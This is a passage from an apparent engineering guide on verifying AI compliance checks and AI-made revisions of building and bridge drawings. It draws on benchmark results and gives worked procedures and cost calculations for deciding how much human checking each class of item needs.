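Checkers may also disagree about how much evidence a verdict needs. *DIAGRAMS* (Iyengar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a model selects the parts of a diagram that support an answer and a person corrects the selection. Two reviewers judged the model's selections for 100 questions about electrical circuits. They agreed on 73 when deciding whether a selection covered every step of the reasoning, and on 85 when it only had to cover the main evidence.

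Some agreement is due to chance, so Iyengar and colleagues also give Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For complete evidence, kappa is 0.464, which implies that the reviewers would agree on about half of the questions by chance. They achieved slightly less than half of the possible improvement over chance. Iyengar and colleagues call the process reproducible, but an engineering firm would probably not be satisfied with two checkers who disagreed on 27 items in 100.

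On circuits, the model's marks also included only 49.5 per cent of the areas that reviewers finally kept, so a checker who looks only at the areas the AI marked could miss the rest. For a wall control, the AI might mark the control and its height but leave out the counter below it, which can change the height limit. The firm can prevent some of these misses if the list of evidence it made before dividing the drawings names any object that changes the limit.

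### Five changes to the checking process

A firm can have the checker decide before seeing the AI's verdict. For passes, the software would show the rule, the element and the relevant sheets, and reveal the AI's answer only after the checker had entered one. The mammography experiment is the main reason to do this. In *EduPanel*, experts rarely changed the ratings they had already given, which suggests that people who commit first are harder to mislead. For the same reason, a checker may stick to a wrong answer when the AI is right, so any disagreement should lead to a new measurement. None of the trials above compared the two orders directly, and the size of the benefit is unknown. Checking this way takes the full time of an item-by-item check, which was five minutes in the clinic example.

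Limiting sessions to about an hour has few drawbacks except a longer schedule. At five minutes per check, a checker could do 12 checks per session, so the 122 clinic passes that concern escape, fire safety or structure would take about ten sessions. NASA's data don't support a strict limit, so this is only a precaution. The time spent on each check may be more informative than session length. A checker who closes a pass in 20 seconds probably didn't measure anything, and the software can list such cases for a second look.

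A firm can also require checkers to record a measurement for each pass, as a strict release gate does for each flag. This makes it harder to approve something because it looks reasonable. If a rule has no number, the checker records an observed fact, such as "door opens outward". The support for this comes from Stewart's simulation, in which plausible errors survived, and from the doctors who sent faulty drafts unedited. Neither tested recorded measurements, so a firm should test the effect itself. The extra work might take a minute per check.

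A firm can also rotate its checkers, so that the person who approved a sheet last time doesn't check the revision. This is a weaker form of the independence that the nuclear rules require. The simulations support a second check, but they don't test rotation. A new checker needs time to learn the project and may not know why an unusual detail is acceptable. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, so if the AI's verdict has to stay visible, the firm should give the check to an experienced engineer.

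A firm can measure a checker by planting errors, just as it measures the AI. A colleague might alter 20 of the 122 critical items in a marked copy, with the precautions already described for planted errors. Together with the two real misses among the 122, that would make 22 violations, raising the rate from 1.6 to 18 per cent. If engineers respond to rarity as Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers did, this would also make the checker more alert to the real violations. Checkers should know that the firm runs such tests, but not when. If the firm uses the results to punish people, it will encourage them to flag everything.

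### The objection about time

These steps could use up all the time that the AI saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors. According to Shryock's summary in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (2026), AI drafts often create more editing work than they save. The researchers compared drafts with what doctors would write, so they measured time only indirectly. Still, some of the requirements engineers Shah and colleagues interviewed had the same complaint.

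In the clinic example, the objection is correct if the firm applies the steps to everything. At five minutes for each check and one more to record it, checking the 922 passes would take about 92 hours. Checking all 1,000 items by hand without the AI would take only about 83 hours.

Confining the steps to the 122 critical passes changes the result:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Verify the 78 flags | 6.5 |
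| Decide the 122 critical passes and record a measurement for each | 12.2 |
| Plant 20 errors, at an assumed ten minutes each | 3.3 |
| Check the 20 altered items again on the live drawings | 2.0 |
| Total | 24.0 |

The firm can skip the last two tasks on most projects, since it doesn't need to test its checkers every time. *Quality Is Free* argues that personal reviews in software add no net cost, because finding a defect before testing saves work later. Building design has no equivalent test phase, but correcting a drawing is still much cheaper than moving a wall.

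This answer leaves eight of the 10 misses among the other 800 passes. Randomly sampling those passes may find some of the eight, but most will probably remain. The firm's choice of critical rules also matters. For example, a rule about signs may look minor, but the engineer should put it on the critical list if it covers exit signs.

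## When an assistant can be trusted to revise part of a design

A firm may also want the AI to correct the violations that the engineer confirms. This is a partial revision, a change to part of an existing design that must leave the rest correct. The assistant can get the requested change wrong or damage something that nobody asked it to touch. Unlike a failed compliance check, which leaves the drawing as it was, a failed revision adds a new error to it.

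The number of dependent values in a revision is the main thing to check before handing it over. A dependent value is a dimension, count or total that must change when another value changes. For example, widening a door shortens the wall beside it.

### Three kinds of revision

| Revision | Example from the clinic | What else must change | Sensible use of an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local edit | Lower a wall control from 47 to 44 inches | Nothing | Make the edit, after which software compares the file with the original |
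| Edit with dependent values | Give door D17 a wider leaf | The opening, the wall dimensions, the door schedule and its totals | Enter new values that a person or ordinary software has calculated |
| Restructuring across sheets | Move the stair by one bay | Floor plans, sections, framing, ducts, lighting and exit distances | Make small edits after an engineer has redesigned the layout |

Some edits that look local affect whether other parts of the design comply. For example, deleting the lower of the two fan controls in the clinic's upstairs waiting room changes no dimension but makes the upper control a violation. The engineer should therefore decide whether a revision is local before the assistant starts.

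### Redesigning a page for new dimensions

*CivilCADBench* (Zheng and colleagues, November 2026), which also measures how well models read civil engineering drawings, includes the test closest to a real revision. Designers often produce a page by adapting a similar one. For example, a bridge may have approach slabs, which carry the road onto the bridge, in two widths. The designer draws the 325 cm slab, then alters a copy of that page for the 350 cm slab.

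Zheng and colleagues built 19 tasks from such pairs in real bridge and tunnel projects. They gave the model the original page as an editable CAD file, images of the other pages in the set, and the new dimensions. They withheld the designer's version of the new page and used it as the answer. For the wider slab, the model had to recalculate the number, layout and length of the reinforcing bars and update two quantity tables. Every value that had to change followed from the new dimensions or the pages supplied.

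The table shows what the three strongest models did with the values that should have changed. The last column compares each model's score for the whole page, including its lines and layers, with the score for returning the original page unchanged.

| Model | Correct new value | Old value left in place | Wrong or missing | Page score compared with an untouched copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48% | 18% | 34% | −6.0 |
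| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49% | 19% | 32% | −8.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40% | 34% | 26% | +1.0 |

GPT-6 Astra usually identified which values the change affected, removing 82 per cent of the outdated ones, but it wrote only 48 per cent of the new values correctly. The four open models in the test wrote between 0 and 38 per cent of the new values correctly.

An untouched copy scored 64.1 out of 100, 6 points more than GPT-6 Astra's pages, because most of a page stays the same when one dimension changes. The copy isn't more useful, because every value that should have changed is out of date. The scoring also matches lines to within 1 mm on the sheet, so a model loses points if it redraws a correct line slightly out of place. The share of correct new values is a better measure of the models' usefulness, though it may be slightly too high because a correct number counts wherever it appears on the page.

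Nineteen tasks are enough to show that an engineer can't accept redesigned pages from these models without recalculating the values, but too few to separate models that score 48 and 49 per cent. The test also leaves out some strong competitors. In *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, Gallagher (2026), who has a background as an architect, tested 13 models on new drawings and ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first. He found that, with skilled guidance, it could produce drawing sets good enough for a permit for simple buildings, while models from the spring of 2026 had produced only crude ones. These are one person's judgments, and new drawings don't test whether a model preserves existing content. But drafting ability has improved fast, so a firm should repeat any test of revisions when a new model comes out.

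### How two errors spoiled every total

One of the 19 tasks concerns an abutment cap, the concrete beam on top of the support at the end of a bridge. The new design lengthens one of its bars, 3A, from 3,430 to 5,042 mm. The new cap is wider than the old one and skewed (set at an angle to the road), so the number and length of other bars change, as do the totals in the schedule.

GPT-6 Astra got bars 1, 2 and 3A right. But it kept the cap rectangular, gave bar 3 a length of 7,902 mm instead of 8,712 mm, and left bar 4 at its old value, so every total was wrong.

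The error in bar 3 is 810 mm, or about 9 per cent of its length. If the cap had 20 such bars, each 25 mm in diameter and weighing 3.85 kg per metre, the schedule would be short by about 62 kg of steel. Worse, bars cut to the scheduled length wouldn't reach the end of the cap.

A reviewer who only added up the schedule might miss this error, because the number of bars, the total length and the total weight can all agree with each other even when one of the bar lengths is wrong. To find it, the reviewer has to calculate the length of bar 3 from the shape of the cap. A length that is 9 per cent too short doesn't look odd in a schedule, and human checkers tend to miss plausible errors.

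### Redrawing one page and redrawing a set

Zheng and colleagues also had the models rebuild existing drawings from images without changing the design, which measures how well a model preserves the existing design. The task resembles work on an old bridge for which only the prints survive.

GPT-6 Astra scored 91.2 on single pages, but its average for the same pages fell to 87.8 when it had to rebuild a whole set of 5 to 14 pages in one run. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 4.5 points, and most of the other models lost more than 20.

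Drawing sets also repeat some values across sheets, such as a beam's length on a plan, a section and a schedule. GPT-6 Astra reproduced 85 per cent of these values, leaving about one in seven missing or wrong. At that rate, a set still needs a full comparison across its sheets.

The models seem to have put too little work into each page of a set. GPT-6 Astra averaged 22 steps, such as running a program or previewing the result, to rebuild a single page, but only 42 to rebuild a set. Sets averaged about eight pages, so that is roughly five steps per page. The losses were greater for text and dimensions than for lines, and they grew with the size of the set, from small at up to seven pages to large at 11 or more. A firm can ask for one sheet at a time and compare the shared values afterwards, although the benchmark didn't test this.

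### Errors that a print doesn't show

A CAD file sorts its contents into named layers, for example one for concrete outlines and another for reinforcement. An engineer can hide or select everything on a layer at once. A print doesn't show the layers, so a file with every reinforcing bar on the outline layer looks the same on paper as a correct one.

In the single-page test, GPT-6 Astra placed nearly all the lines correctly, but only about 62 per cent of the correctly placed points were on the right layer. A smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, did best on layers. Zheng and colleagues also gave the models a script that reported faults such as an unknown layer name or the wrong type of line. The script changed the scores of the two GPT-6 models by less than one point, probably because it could not detect a line on the wrong layer if that layer was one of the nine permitted.

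If a later designer hides the outline layer to count the reinforcement, any bars on that layer disappear too, and the count comes out low. Software that measures quantities by layer would also undercount them.

These models had to infer the layers from an image alone. In a revision, the assistant normally has the original file, so most objects already have a layer and only new or redrawn ones are at risk of being on the wrong layer. This is a good reason to have the assistant edit the existing file instead of redrawing the page from an image. After a revision, the engineer should also compare the files themselves, since two prints can match even when their layers differ.

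### Reading well and revising badly

Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that an assistant that reads drawings well will not necessarily revise them well. They asked models 330 questions in two ways, once with the relevant pages plus two similar but irrelevant ones, and once with the whole unit of about 30 pages, in which the model had to find the evidence itself. GPT-6 Astra answered 96.1 per cent correctly with the selected pages and 94.5 per cent with the full unit. Most of the other models scored between three and eight points lower with the full unit, and the weakest model's score fell from 40.0 to 8.2 per cent.

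Selecting the sheets in advance therefore matters less for the strongest model than for the others. But that model wrote fewer than half of the new values correctly in the redesign tasks, so finding and reading the right page can't have been its main difficulty.

The models' ranking also changed with the task. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about single sheets, 60.4 per cent against 72.2, but higher on rebuilding a page, 81.3 against 59.8. A usable file needs every line and number, not just the few facts an answer depends on. A tool that has done well at compliance checks therefore still needs a separate test before it revises anything.

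### What happens over many edits

Real drawings go through many rounds of changes, and a little damage in each round can add up. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this effect in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* using DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of text documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and programming.

The method relies on edits that can be undone. In one example, the model splits an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense. In a fresh session, it then merges the files back into one, in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so nobody has to write out the correct answer by hand. The benchmark chains ten of these round trips, each starting from the result of the last:

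score after 20 edits = similarity between the original document and the result of ten round trips

A different program for each field calculates the similarity from the content of the document. The program for recipes ignores the order of the ingredients but penalises a change from 200 to 800 grams of butter.

In tests of 19 models by Laban and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 80.9 per cent of the content after 20 edits, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 73.1 per cent and GPT-5.4 kept 71.5 per cent. These three lost an average of 25 per cent, while the average loss across all 19 models was about half the content. Tools for running code and writing files didn't help, and GPT-5.4 scored about three points lower with them. However, the researchers used a basic set-up and left more sophisticated ones to future work.

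Larger documents suffered more, and the difference grew with the number of edits. These are the scores for GPT-5.4:

| Length of document | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1 | 79.0 |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

A drawing can easily exceed the largest of these sizes. The median page in *CivilCADBench* has 523 objects, so even at 20 tokens each, the file would be about 10,000 tokens of text. An assistant that changes a few objects by running a program doesn't have to rewrite the other 500, so its results may be better than these figures.

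About 80 per cent of the loss came from critical failures, which Laban and colleagues defined as a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip. Between these failures, the models often returned the document almost intact. For GPT-5.4, 14 per cent of runs had a critical failure within the first two edits and 55 per cent had one by the twentieth. An engineer who tries an assistant on a couple of edits will therefore probably see good results and may conclude too early that it is safe. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to notice.

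Edits that reorganised the whole document, such as splitting, merging and sorting into categories, caused more damage than local edits, such as changing particular words. This supports treating the two kinds of edit differently. Results also vary a great deal by field. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models finished with practically no loss.

The benchmark behind these figures tests text and includes no engineering drawings. Newer models have superseded all the leading ones it tested, and no paper seems to have repeated the test with them yet. The OpenAI models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months, so current models may well lose less than 25 per cent. Nobody corrected the documents between edits, whereas a firm can stop the damage from accumulating by checking each revision before starting the next.

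The round-trip method also can't show whether an assistant updated dependent values, which matters for design work. If the assistant widens a slab but doesn't change bar 4, and then narrows the slab again, the drawing returns to its original state and gets a perfect score. The method can still reveal damage to the rest of the document.

### Vague and incomplete instructions

An incomplete instruction can also spoil a revision. For *DrafterBench*, Li, Dong and Shao (2025) collected more than 100 marked-up drawing files from design firms and construction companies and turned them into 1,920 tasks. In each task, a model had to add, change, move or reformat text, tables or lines in a PDF drawing by calling software functions. The best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 79.9 out of 100, though the models date from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

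Li, Dong and Shao checked each model's function calls against the correct sequence, because some mistakes don't show on the drawing. A model might make the right change but fail to save it, or perform an extra operation with no visible effect. The models did each kind of step reasonably well but were about 20 points worse at getting all the important details of a revision right, and one wrong operation is enough to make a drawing wrong.

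The scores also depended on the wording of the task. When instructions gave exact values, o1 scored 89.8. It scored 74.0 when the values were vague, as in an instruction to move a table "to the left a little". Most models scored more than 10 points lower on instructions that lacked essential information, such as a request to add a missing dimension without giving its value, than on complete ones.

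Part of that drop comes from how the benchmark scores responses. When an instruction was incomplete, the models had to log it and carry on, but they often asked the user for the missing value, which counted as an error. In a firm where an engineer is available, asking is the better response. When a value is vague, the benchmark scores a reasonable guess as correct, which may be fine for the position of a table but not for the width of an exit. An engineer should tell the assistant to stop and ask whenever a dimension is missing or unclear.

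Tasks that involve several programs still appear to be very difficult for AI models. More recently, *EngiWorld* (2026) tested seven leading models on 1,301 tasks in 26 professional engineering programs. The best model scored 44.7 out of 100, and on tasks that needed coordination between programs, only 3.6 per cent of runs succeeded. Restructuring a building often means changing an architectural model, a structural analysis and an equipment schedule, each in a different program, so this result is a strong reason not to hand the whole revision to an assistant.

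### When the model updates itself

Some design software uses parametric models, which store the relations between dimensions as well as the dimensions themselves, so it can recalculate dependent values automatically. If a hole must go through a housing and somebody makes the housing deeper, the software extends the hole. The assistant then has to change only one number, if the stored relations are correct.

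In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined whether GPT-6 Astra could create such relations. They gave it 11 mechanical models that recorded only the finished shape, and it rebuilt each as a parametric model. Five of the results contained invalid solids, such as shapes that intersect themselves, so Zou and colleagues continued with only the other six. Testers changed ten dimensions in each, one at a time. A change passed if it took effect, the dependent geometry updated correctly, the solid stayed valid and the tester could restore the original.

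Of the 60 changes, 52 passed. Only four of the 11 models passed every change tested on them, and three of those were simple parts. In one failure, the model looked correct until a tester made a housing deeper. The holes didn't extend with it, and the new material closed their openings.

The 52 out of 60 measures how often the relations that GPT-6 Astra built still held after people made these changes, not how often an AI's own revisions succeed. The figure would probably have been lower if the test had included the five invalid models, among them all three complex ones.

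Before an assistant revises a parametric model, whatever the model's origin, the engineer can test it by changing each important dimension in a copy, checking whether the dependent parts change with it, and then restoring it. If they do, the engineer can leave the software to calculate the dependent values. Many building drawings have few or no relations between dimensions, so someone must calculate each dependent value separately.

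### A procedure for one revision

The evidence supports the following order of work:

1. State what may change, by sheet, element and value.
2. List the dependent values before the assistant starts.
3. Have the assistant edit a copy of the current file.
4. Compare everything outside the permitted area with the original.
5. Recompute the dependent values without using the assistant's figures.
6. Rerun every check that the revision could affect.

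For example, door D17 in the clinic drawings has a 32-inch leaf, which leaves too little clear width, so the engineer decides on a 36-inch leaf. The opening is 2 inches wider than the leaf. The door is on sheet 2, and its details are in the schedule on sheet 5. The engineer writes that the assistant may change the door, its opening, the wall on the latch side, and the entries for this door type on sheet 5. The hinge side of the opening must stay where it is.

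The list of dependent values is short:

| Value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the opening | 34 inches | 38 inches |
| Wall on the hinge side | 40 inches | 40 inches |
| Wall on the latch side | 70 inches | 66 inches |
| Total length of the wall | 144 inches | 144 inches |
| Number of doors with a 32-inch leaf | 4 | 3 |
| Number of doors with a 36-inch leaf | 50 | 51 |

The list should also include the two values that must stay the same. If the assistant widens the opening without shortening the wall on the latch side, the mistake is obvious because the three parts add up to 148 inches instead of 144.

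Listing the dependent values first lets the engineer calculate them before the assistant revises the design. In a larger revision with 50 dependent values, at GPT-6 Astra's rates in the redesign tasks, about 24 of the new values would be right, 9 would still be the old ones and 17 would be wrong or missing. The engineer would have to calculate all 50 to find out which were right. It makes more sense to calculate them beforehand, in a spreadsheet or a parametric model, and have the assistant enter the results, which turns a hard revision into a series of local edits. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this method, so a firm should measure whether the assistant enters the values correctly.

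### Comparing the copy with the original

Once the assistant has finished, conventional software can compare the original and revised files and list every object added, removed or changed. The list should include layers and hidden objects. Any difference outside the permitted area counts as a fault until the engineer has explained it.

A file that opens without an error may still contain damage. *PatchWrite* (2026), which deals with edits to scientific manuscripts, found that a repaired manuscript could compile every time even though the repair had damaged a line unrelated to the original fault. *WordInferBench* (2026) describes assistants that edited the code inside a Word file directly. The edit looked correct in the code, but Word could reject the file or silently discard the change. The engineer should therefore open the revised drawing in the firm's usual program, save it, and run the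 comparison on the saved version.

Novo Construction, a Californian contractor, uses an AI tool called Buildcheck to compare drawing packages. Its chief information officer, Colin Stoner, told Thibault (2026), in *Trust but verify*, that the tool saved time. Contractors often receive a new set of drawings as PDFs, with no CAD files and no reliable list of changes, so a tool that finds and describes the differences is useful.

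Novo's account shows that a working firm finds the tool worth using, but time saved doesn't measure how many changes the tool misses. The vendor also says, in an interview in Construction Executive's *A New Vision for AI*, that construction experts verify every AI output before the customer receives it. If Novo's results went through the same review, they reflect the work of the software and the experts together, and a firm using an unreviewed tool shouldn't expect the same quality.

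If an engineer has both CAD files, ordinary software can list every difference without an AI. An AI can then help group and describe them. If only prints exist, the engineer can lay one over the other and look for changes, but this won't reveal an item on the wrong layer.

Step 5 is necessary because comparison with the original works well only outside the permitted area, where nothing should differ. Inside that area, a correct new value and a wrong one both appear as changes. A dependent value that the assistant forgot to update doesn't appear, because it still matches the original. For D17, the comparison would show the new opening but not the old wall dimension of 70 inches, which only the list of dependent values would reveal.

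### Recomputing and checking again

Whoever recomputes the values should start from the same facts as the assistant, such as the wall length and leaf width, not from its intermediate results. For the abutment cap, that means working out each bar from the cap's shape before moving on to the totals. If the engineer prepared the values in advance, a second person or a separate program should recalculate the important ones, since an error in them would otherwise go straight into the drawing.

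The last step covers more than the rule that prompted the revision. For D17, the engineer measures the new clear width and repeats the checks on the space in front of the door and the fire rating of the new leaf. The revision changed sheets 2 and 5, so the engineer also repeats the interface checks that involve the door. The opening now extends 4 inches further on the latch side, so a light switch shown 3 inches from the old opening on the electrical plan (sheet 10) would now be in the doorway. The engineer couldn't find this conflict from the architectural sheets alone. A rule engine can rerun the coded checks on the whole model in a few minutes, so there is little reason to limit those checks to the changed area.

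For one door, all this may take longer than having a drafter make the change. The assistant is more likely to save time on repetitive work, such as correcting the height of a grab bar on 20 elevations. The engineer then writes the permitted change once, and the file comparison should show exactly 20 differences.

### Testing an assistant on old revisions

A firm can build its own version of the redesign test from its archive. Each test case needs the drawings from before and after a revision and the instruction the designer received. The firm gives the assistant the earlier drawing and the instruction, then compares the assistant's revision with the one the designer issued. An engineer should review any difference before counting it as an error, because the designer may have made a mistake or there may be more than one acceptable answer.

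For each kind of revision, the firm should count:

- new values that are correct;
- old values that should have changed and didn't;
- new values that are wrong or missing;
- values and objects outside the permitted area that the assistant altered.

In the redesign tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best page score of the three leading models because it changed less of the page, but it also left the largest number of outdated values in place. A single overall score would not show this difference.

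Partial credit can mislead in the same way. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a test of edits to office documents, lists tasks on which an assistant scored 90 out of 100 and still failed the strict check. The firm should count a revision to an engineering drawing as successful only if everything is right.

For local edits, a firm could reasonably let an assistant work on a copy after about 60 test edits without a fault. By the rule of three, up to 5 per cent of such edits might still go wrong, but the file comparison should catch any damage outside the permitted area, and a person can confirm the one value that was supposed to change. For edits with dependent values, 60 clean tests would be weaker evidence because the next revision may involve a relation that none of the tests contained, so the firm should keep the independent calculation however well the assistant has done.

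Restructuring needs an engineer from the start. Moving the clinic's stair by one bay raises questions about exit routes, beams and room use that have no single correct answer, and the engineer in responsible charge has to settle them. After the engineer has redesigned the layout, the assistant can help make the changes in small steps, such as moving the stair on one plan or updating one schedule. Each step should start from the last version that a person has checked. If a step goes wrong, the firm should return to that version instead of asking the assistant to undo its work, because undoing it is another edit and can cause further damage.

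## How to decide between checking every item, sampling and full automation

An engineer could examine all 922 passes on the clinic drawings, examine some of them, or accept them all. The best choice may differ between classes of checks. A class groups similar rules applied to similar evidence, such as all the door widths. The choice depends mainly on how often a pass in that class misses a violation and how serious that violation would be.

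### When examining a pass is worth the cost

The calculation needs the cost of examining one pass and three other quantities:

- *q*, the chance that the pass hides a violation;
- *d*, the chance that the person examining it finds the violation;
- *C*, the cost of a miss.

If the engineer accepts the pass, the expected loss is *q* × *C*. If the engineer examines it, the firm pays for the examination and still has an expected loss of *q* × (1 − *d*) × *C*, because people overlook some violations. Examining the pass is therefore worthwhile when:

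*q* × *d* × *C* > cost of the examination

The following inputs are illustrative. The AI missed 10 violations among 922 passes, so *q* is about 1.1 per cent. The engineer finds 85 per cent of the violations in the passes examined. Each examination takes three minutes and costs $6 at $120 an hour. The break-even cost of a miss is 6 ÷ (10/922 × 0.85), or about $650. If a miss would cost more than that, the engineer should examine the pass. For a well-tested rule engine with a *q* of 0.01 per cent, the break-even cost rises to about $71,000.

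Three minutes per examination is realistic only if the engineer works through one class at a time with the clause already open. If an examination takes five minutes, as assumed earlier for a mixed set of checks, it costs $10 and the break-even cost is about $1,080.

*C* is the average extra cost of finding a violation later instead of now. For wall controls at the wrong height, the building department might catch half of the missed violations, at $300 each for a corrected sheet. If the other half cost $1,500 each to fix after construction, *C* is $900.

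The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Input | Range | Break-even cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time to examine a pass | 2 to 5 minutes | $430 to $1,080 |
| Chance that the person finds the violation (*d*) | 95% to 60% | $580 to $920 |
| Chance that the pass hides a violation (*q*) | 5% to 0.01% | $140 to $71,000 |

Doubling *q* has the same effect as doubling *d*, but *q* is far more uncertain. An engineer can estimate the time and the detection rate to within a factor of two, whereas *q* can differ by a factor of 500 between a rule engine and a language model following lines on a crowded sheet. *C* also varies widely, but the engineer usually knows whether a mistake would mean moving a switch or rebuilding a stair.

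### Why each class needs its own estimate

An average over all 922 passes can lead to the wrong decision. The clinic's passes might divide as follows:

| Class | Passes | Misses | *q* | Break-even cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape, fire separation and structure | 122 | 2 | 1.6% | $430 |
| Other checks that depend on notes or symbols | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | $140 |
| Everything else | 700 | 3 | 0.4% | $1,650 |
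| All passes | 922 | 10 | 1.1% | $650 |

If the 700 passes in the third class are checks like the height of a wall control, a miss costs $900. That is below the class's own break-even cost of $1,650, so it is better to leave them unexamined. An engineer who used the overall break-even cost of $650 would examine them all, spending $4,200 to find two or three violations and save about $2,300.

The first two classes are worth examining because a miss about escape or structure can be very expensive, and misses about notes and symbols are common enough to justify the work even when each one is cheap to fix.

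Even if a tool is equally good at checking every rule, *q* will differ between rules because designers break some more often than others. In Seattle's trial of CivCheck on plans for small residential buildings, 75 per cent of sampled applications had an error on maximum lot coverage (the share of a site that buildings may occupy), but only 6 per cent had one on minimum stair width, according to the city's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*. These percentages are rough because they appear to come from samples of only about 12 and 18 applications.

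A tool that caught 90 per cent of both kinds of error and raised no false alarms would have a *q* of about 23 per cent for lot coverage and 0.6 per cent for stair width. The break-even costs would be about $30 and $1,200. A miss on stair width could cost far more than $1,200, so a person might still need to check both classes.

### Three plans for the 1,000 checks

The next table compares three ways to review the clinic drawings, assuming that the engineer finds 85 per cent of violations in items without an AI flag and confirms every real violation that the AI flags.

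| Plan | Items examined | Hours at 3 minutes each | Hours at 5 minutes each | Violations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item by hand, without the AI | 1,000 | 50 | 83 | 7.5 |
| The AI's flags only | 78 | 4 | 6.5 | 10 |
| The flags, plus every pass in the first two classes | 300 | 15 | 25 | 4 |

The third plan leaves fewer violations than checking everything by hand and takes less than a third of the time. The AI finds 40 of the 50 violations, and the engineer concentrates on the 222 passes that contain seven of the other 10. Examining these passes finds about six violations and costs $1,332, at $6 each.

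This result depends on what share of correct flags the engineer dismisses. If the share were 15 per cent, another six violations would stay in the drawings under the second and third plans, and the third plan would be worse than checking by hand. At about 9 per cent, the third plan and checking by hand would be level. Verifying flags carefully is therefore as important as choosing the right passes.

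Full automation would leave the same 10 violations as the second plan and save the four to seven hours of verification, but designers would then change 38 details that already comply. An engineer could instead verify the flags and examine all 922 passes, which would take 50 hours at three minutes each and leave about 1.5 violations. Each additional violation found in the third class would cost about $1,650.

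### Where the calculation fails

**The law may require the check.** A nuclear plant's owner must have someone verify a safety-related design however small *q* is, and a cost calculation cannot replace an engineer in responsible charge. The calculation applies only to checks that the engineer is free to skip.

**A miss could be catastrophic.** A person should examine these checks whatever the calculation shows. If a structural failure would cost $50 million and *q* is 0.01 per cent, examining a pass for $6 saves an expected $4,250. If a vendor claimed that *q* was one in ten million, the expected saving would be only $4.25, and the calculation would favour accepting the pass. But nobody could confirm that claim, since it would take about 30 million clean passes. A firm may also underestimate *C* by counting only its own losses, when the people in the building would suffer most of the harm.

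**When *q* is unknown**, as is normal with a new tool, the engineer should examine every pass in a class until there is enough evidence to estimate *q*, because a guess can be wrong by a factor of 100.

The calculation also treats each miss separately. If one wrong rule lets through 60 doors that are too narrow, the firm has to pay for all 60 at once. A firm that couldn't afford this should examine more passes than the average cost would justify, or at least one pass from each group that depends on the same rule and the same source of data.

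### How a tool earns less checking

In a parallel trial, people review drawings as usual while the tool checks the same drawings, and the firm compares the results. The firm acts only on the reviewers' findings, so the tool's mistakes do not affect the design. The reviewers should finish before they see the tool's findings, and a second person should settle any disagreement.

A firm can start by testing the tool on old projects. Port Orchard, Washington, planned to do this before launching the PermittableAI tool for single-family homes. According to Kitsap Daily News' *New AI tool to streamline residential building permits in PO* (2026), the city would upload past permits and compare the tool's corrections with those its own reviewers had made. A developer already using the tool reported that it caught about 85 per cent of the staff's comments.

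PermittableAI hopes that city staff will eventually do a less thorough review of applications it has screened. Port Orchard's community development director said it was too early to know whether this would work. The developer's figure alone wouldn't justify a less thorough review, since the tool missed about 15 per cent of the comments and these may include the most serious.

The firm should decide before the trial how many misses it will accept in each class, or it will be tempted to approve whatever result it gets. In its CivCheck pilot, the City of Seattle aimed for at least 80 per cent of users to find business value in the tool and 80 per cent to rate the experience positively, but it gave no number for acceptable accuracy. It then called the checks "very accurate", though without a limit nobody can say whether the tool passed.

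Under the decision rule, accepting passes is cheaper when the rate at which a person would find misses among them is below the cost of an examination divided by *C*. For wall controls, this limit is 6 ÷ 900, or about one in 150. The engineer can measure the rate directly from a sample, without knowing *q* and *d* separately.

By the rule of three, the firm needs a clean sample of about 3 × 900 ÷ 6 = 450 passes to be reasonably sure that the rate is below the limit. Examining it costs $2,700, three times the cost of one miss. The ratio is the same for any class, because a sample of 3 × *C* ÷ (cost of an examination) passes costs 3 × *C* to examine.

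One project rarely has enough passes for this, but a firm could examine 45 in each of ten similar projects, though even those 450 may not be enough. In the clinic's third class, a person would find a miss in about 0.36 per cent of the passes, which is within the limit, but a sample of 450 would have only about a one-in-five chance of containing no misses. A firm that found one or two would have to enlarge the sample before deciding.

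Sampling becomes impractical when a miss is very expensive. At $50,000 per miss, the firm would need 25,000 clean passes. It is cheaper to plant violations in test drawings and measure the share the tool misses. Multiplying that share by the share of designs that break the rule gives roughly *q*. If 1 per cent of designs break the rule and the tool flags all 300 planted violations, it probably misses fewer than 1 per cent of violations, so *q* is probably below 0.01 per cent. At ten minutes per planted violation, the test costs about $6,000. It is valid only if the planted violations resemble real ones, which is easier to ensure for a rule engine than for a language model.

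**Firms should extend the tool's use one class at a time.** A firm might first accept, without hand checking, a rule engine's passes on door widths it measures in a building model. Later it could add schedule values that a language model extracts. Success with the first class is no evidence about the second. If a class exceeds its limit, the firm returns that class to hand checking and continues using the tool for the others.

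**The final trial should test a fixed version.** Calibrating CivCheck during the Seattle trial was a sensible way to develop the tool, but the final figures mix results from before and after the adjustments. A firm's final trial should also be on drawings that nobody used to adjust the tool.

**Repeat the test after a change.** The amount of testing depends on what changed:

| Change | Test to repeat |
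|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the language model | All the planted violations, then a sample of passes from each class |
| The jurisdiction adopts a new code edition | Each changed rule, with values just above and just below the new limit |
| The firm takes on a new type of project | A parallel trial for each class, even if the software is the same |

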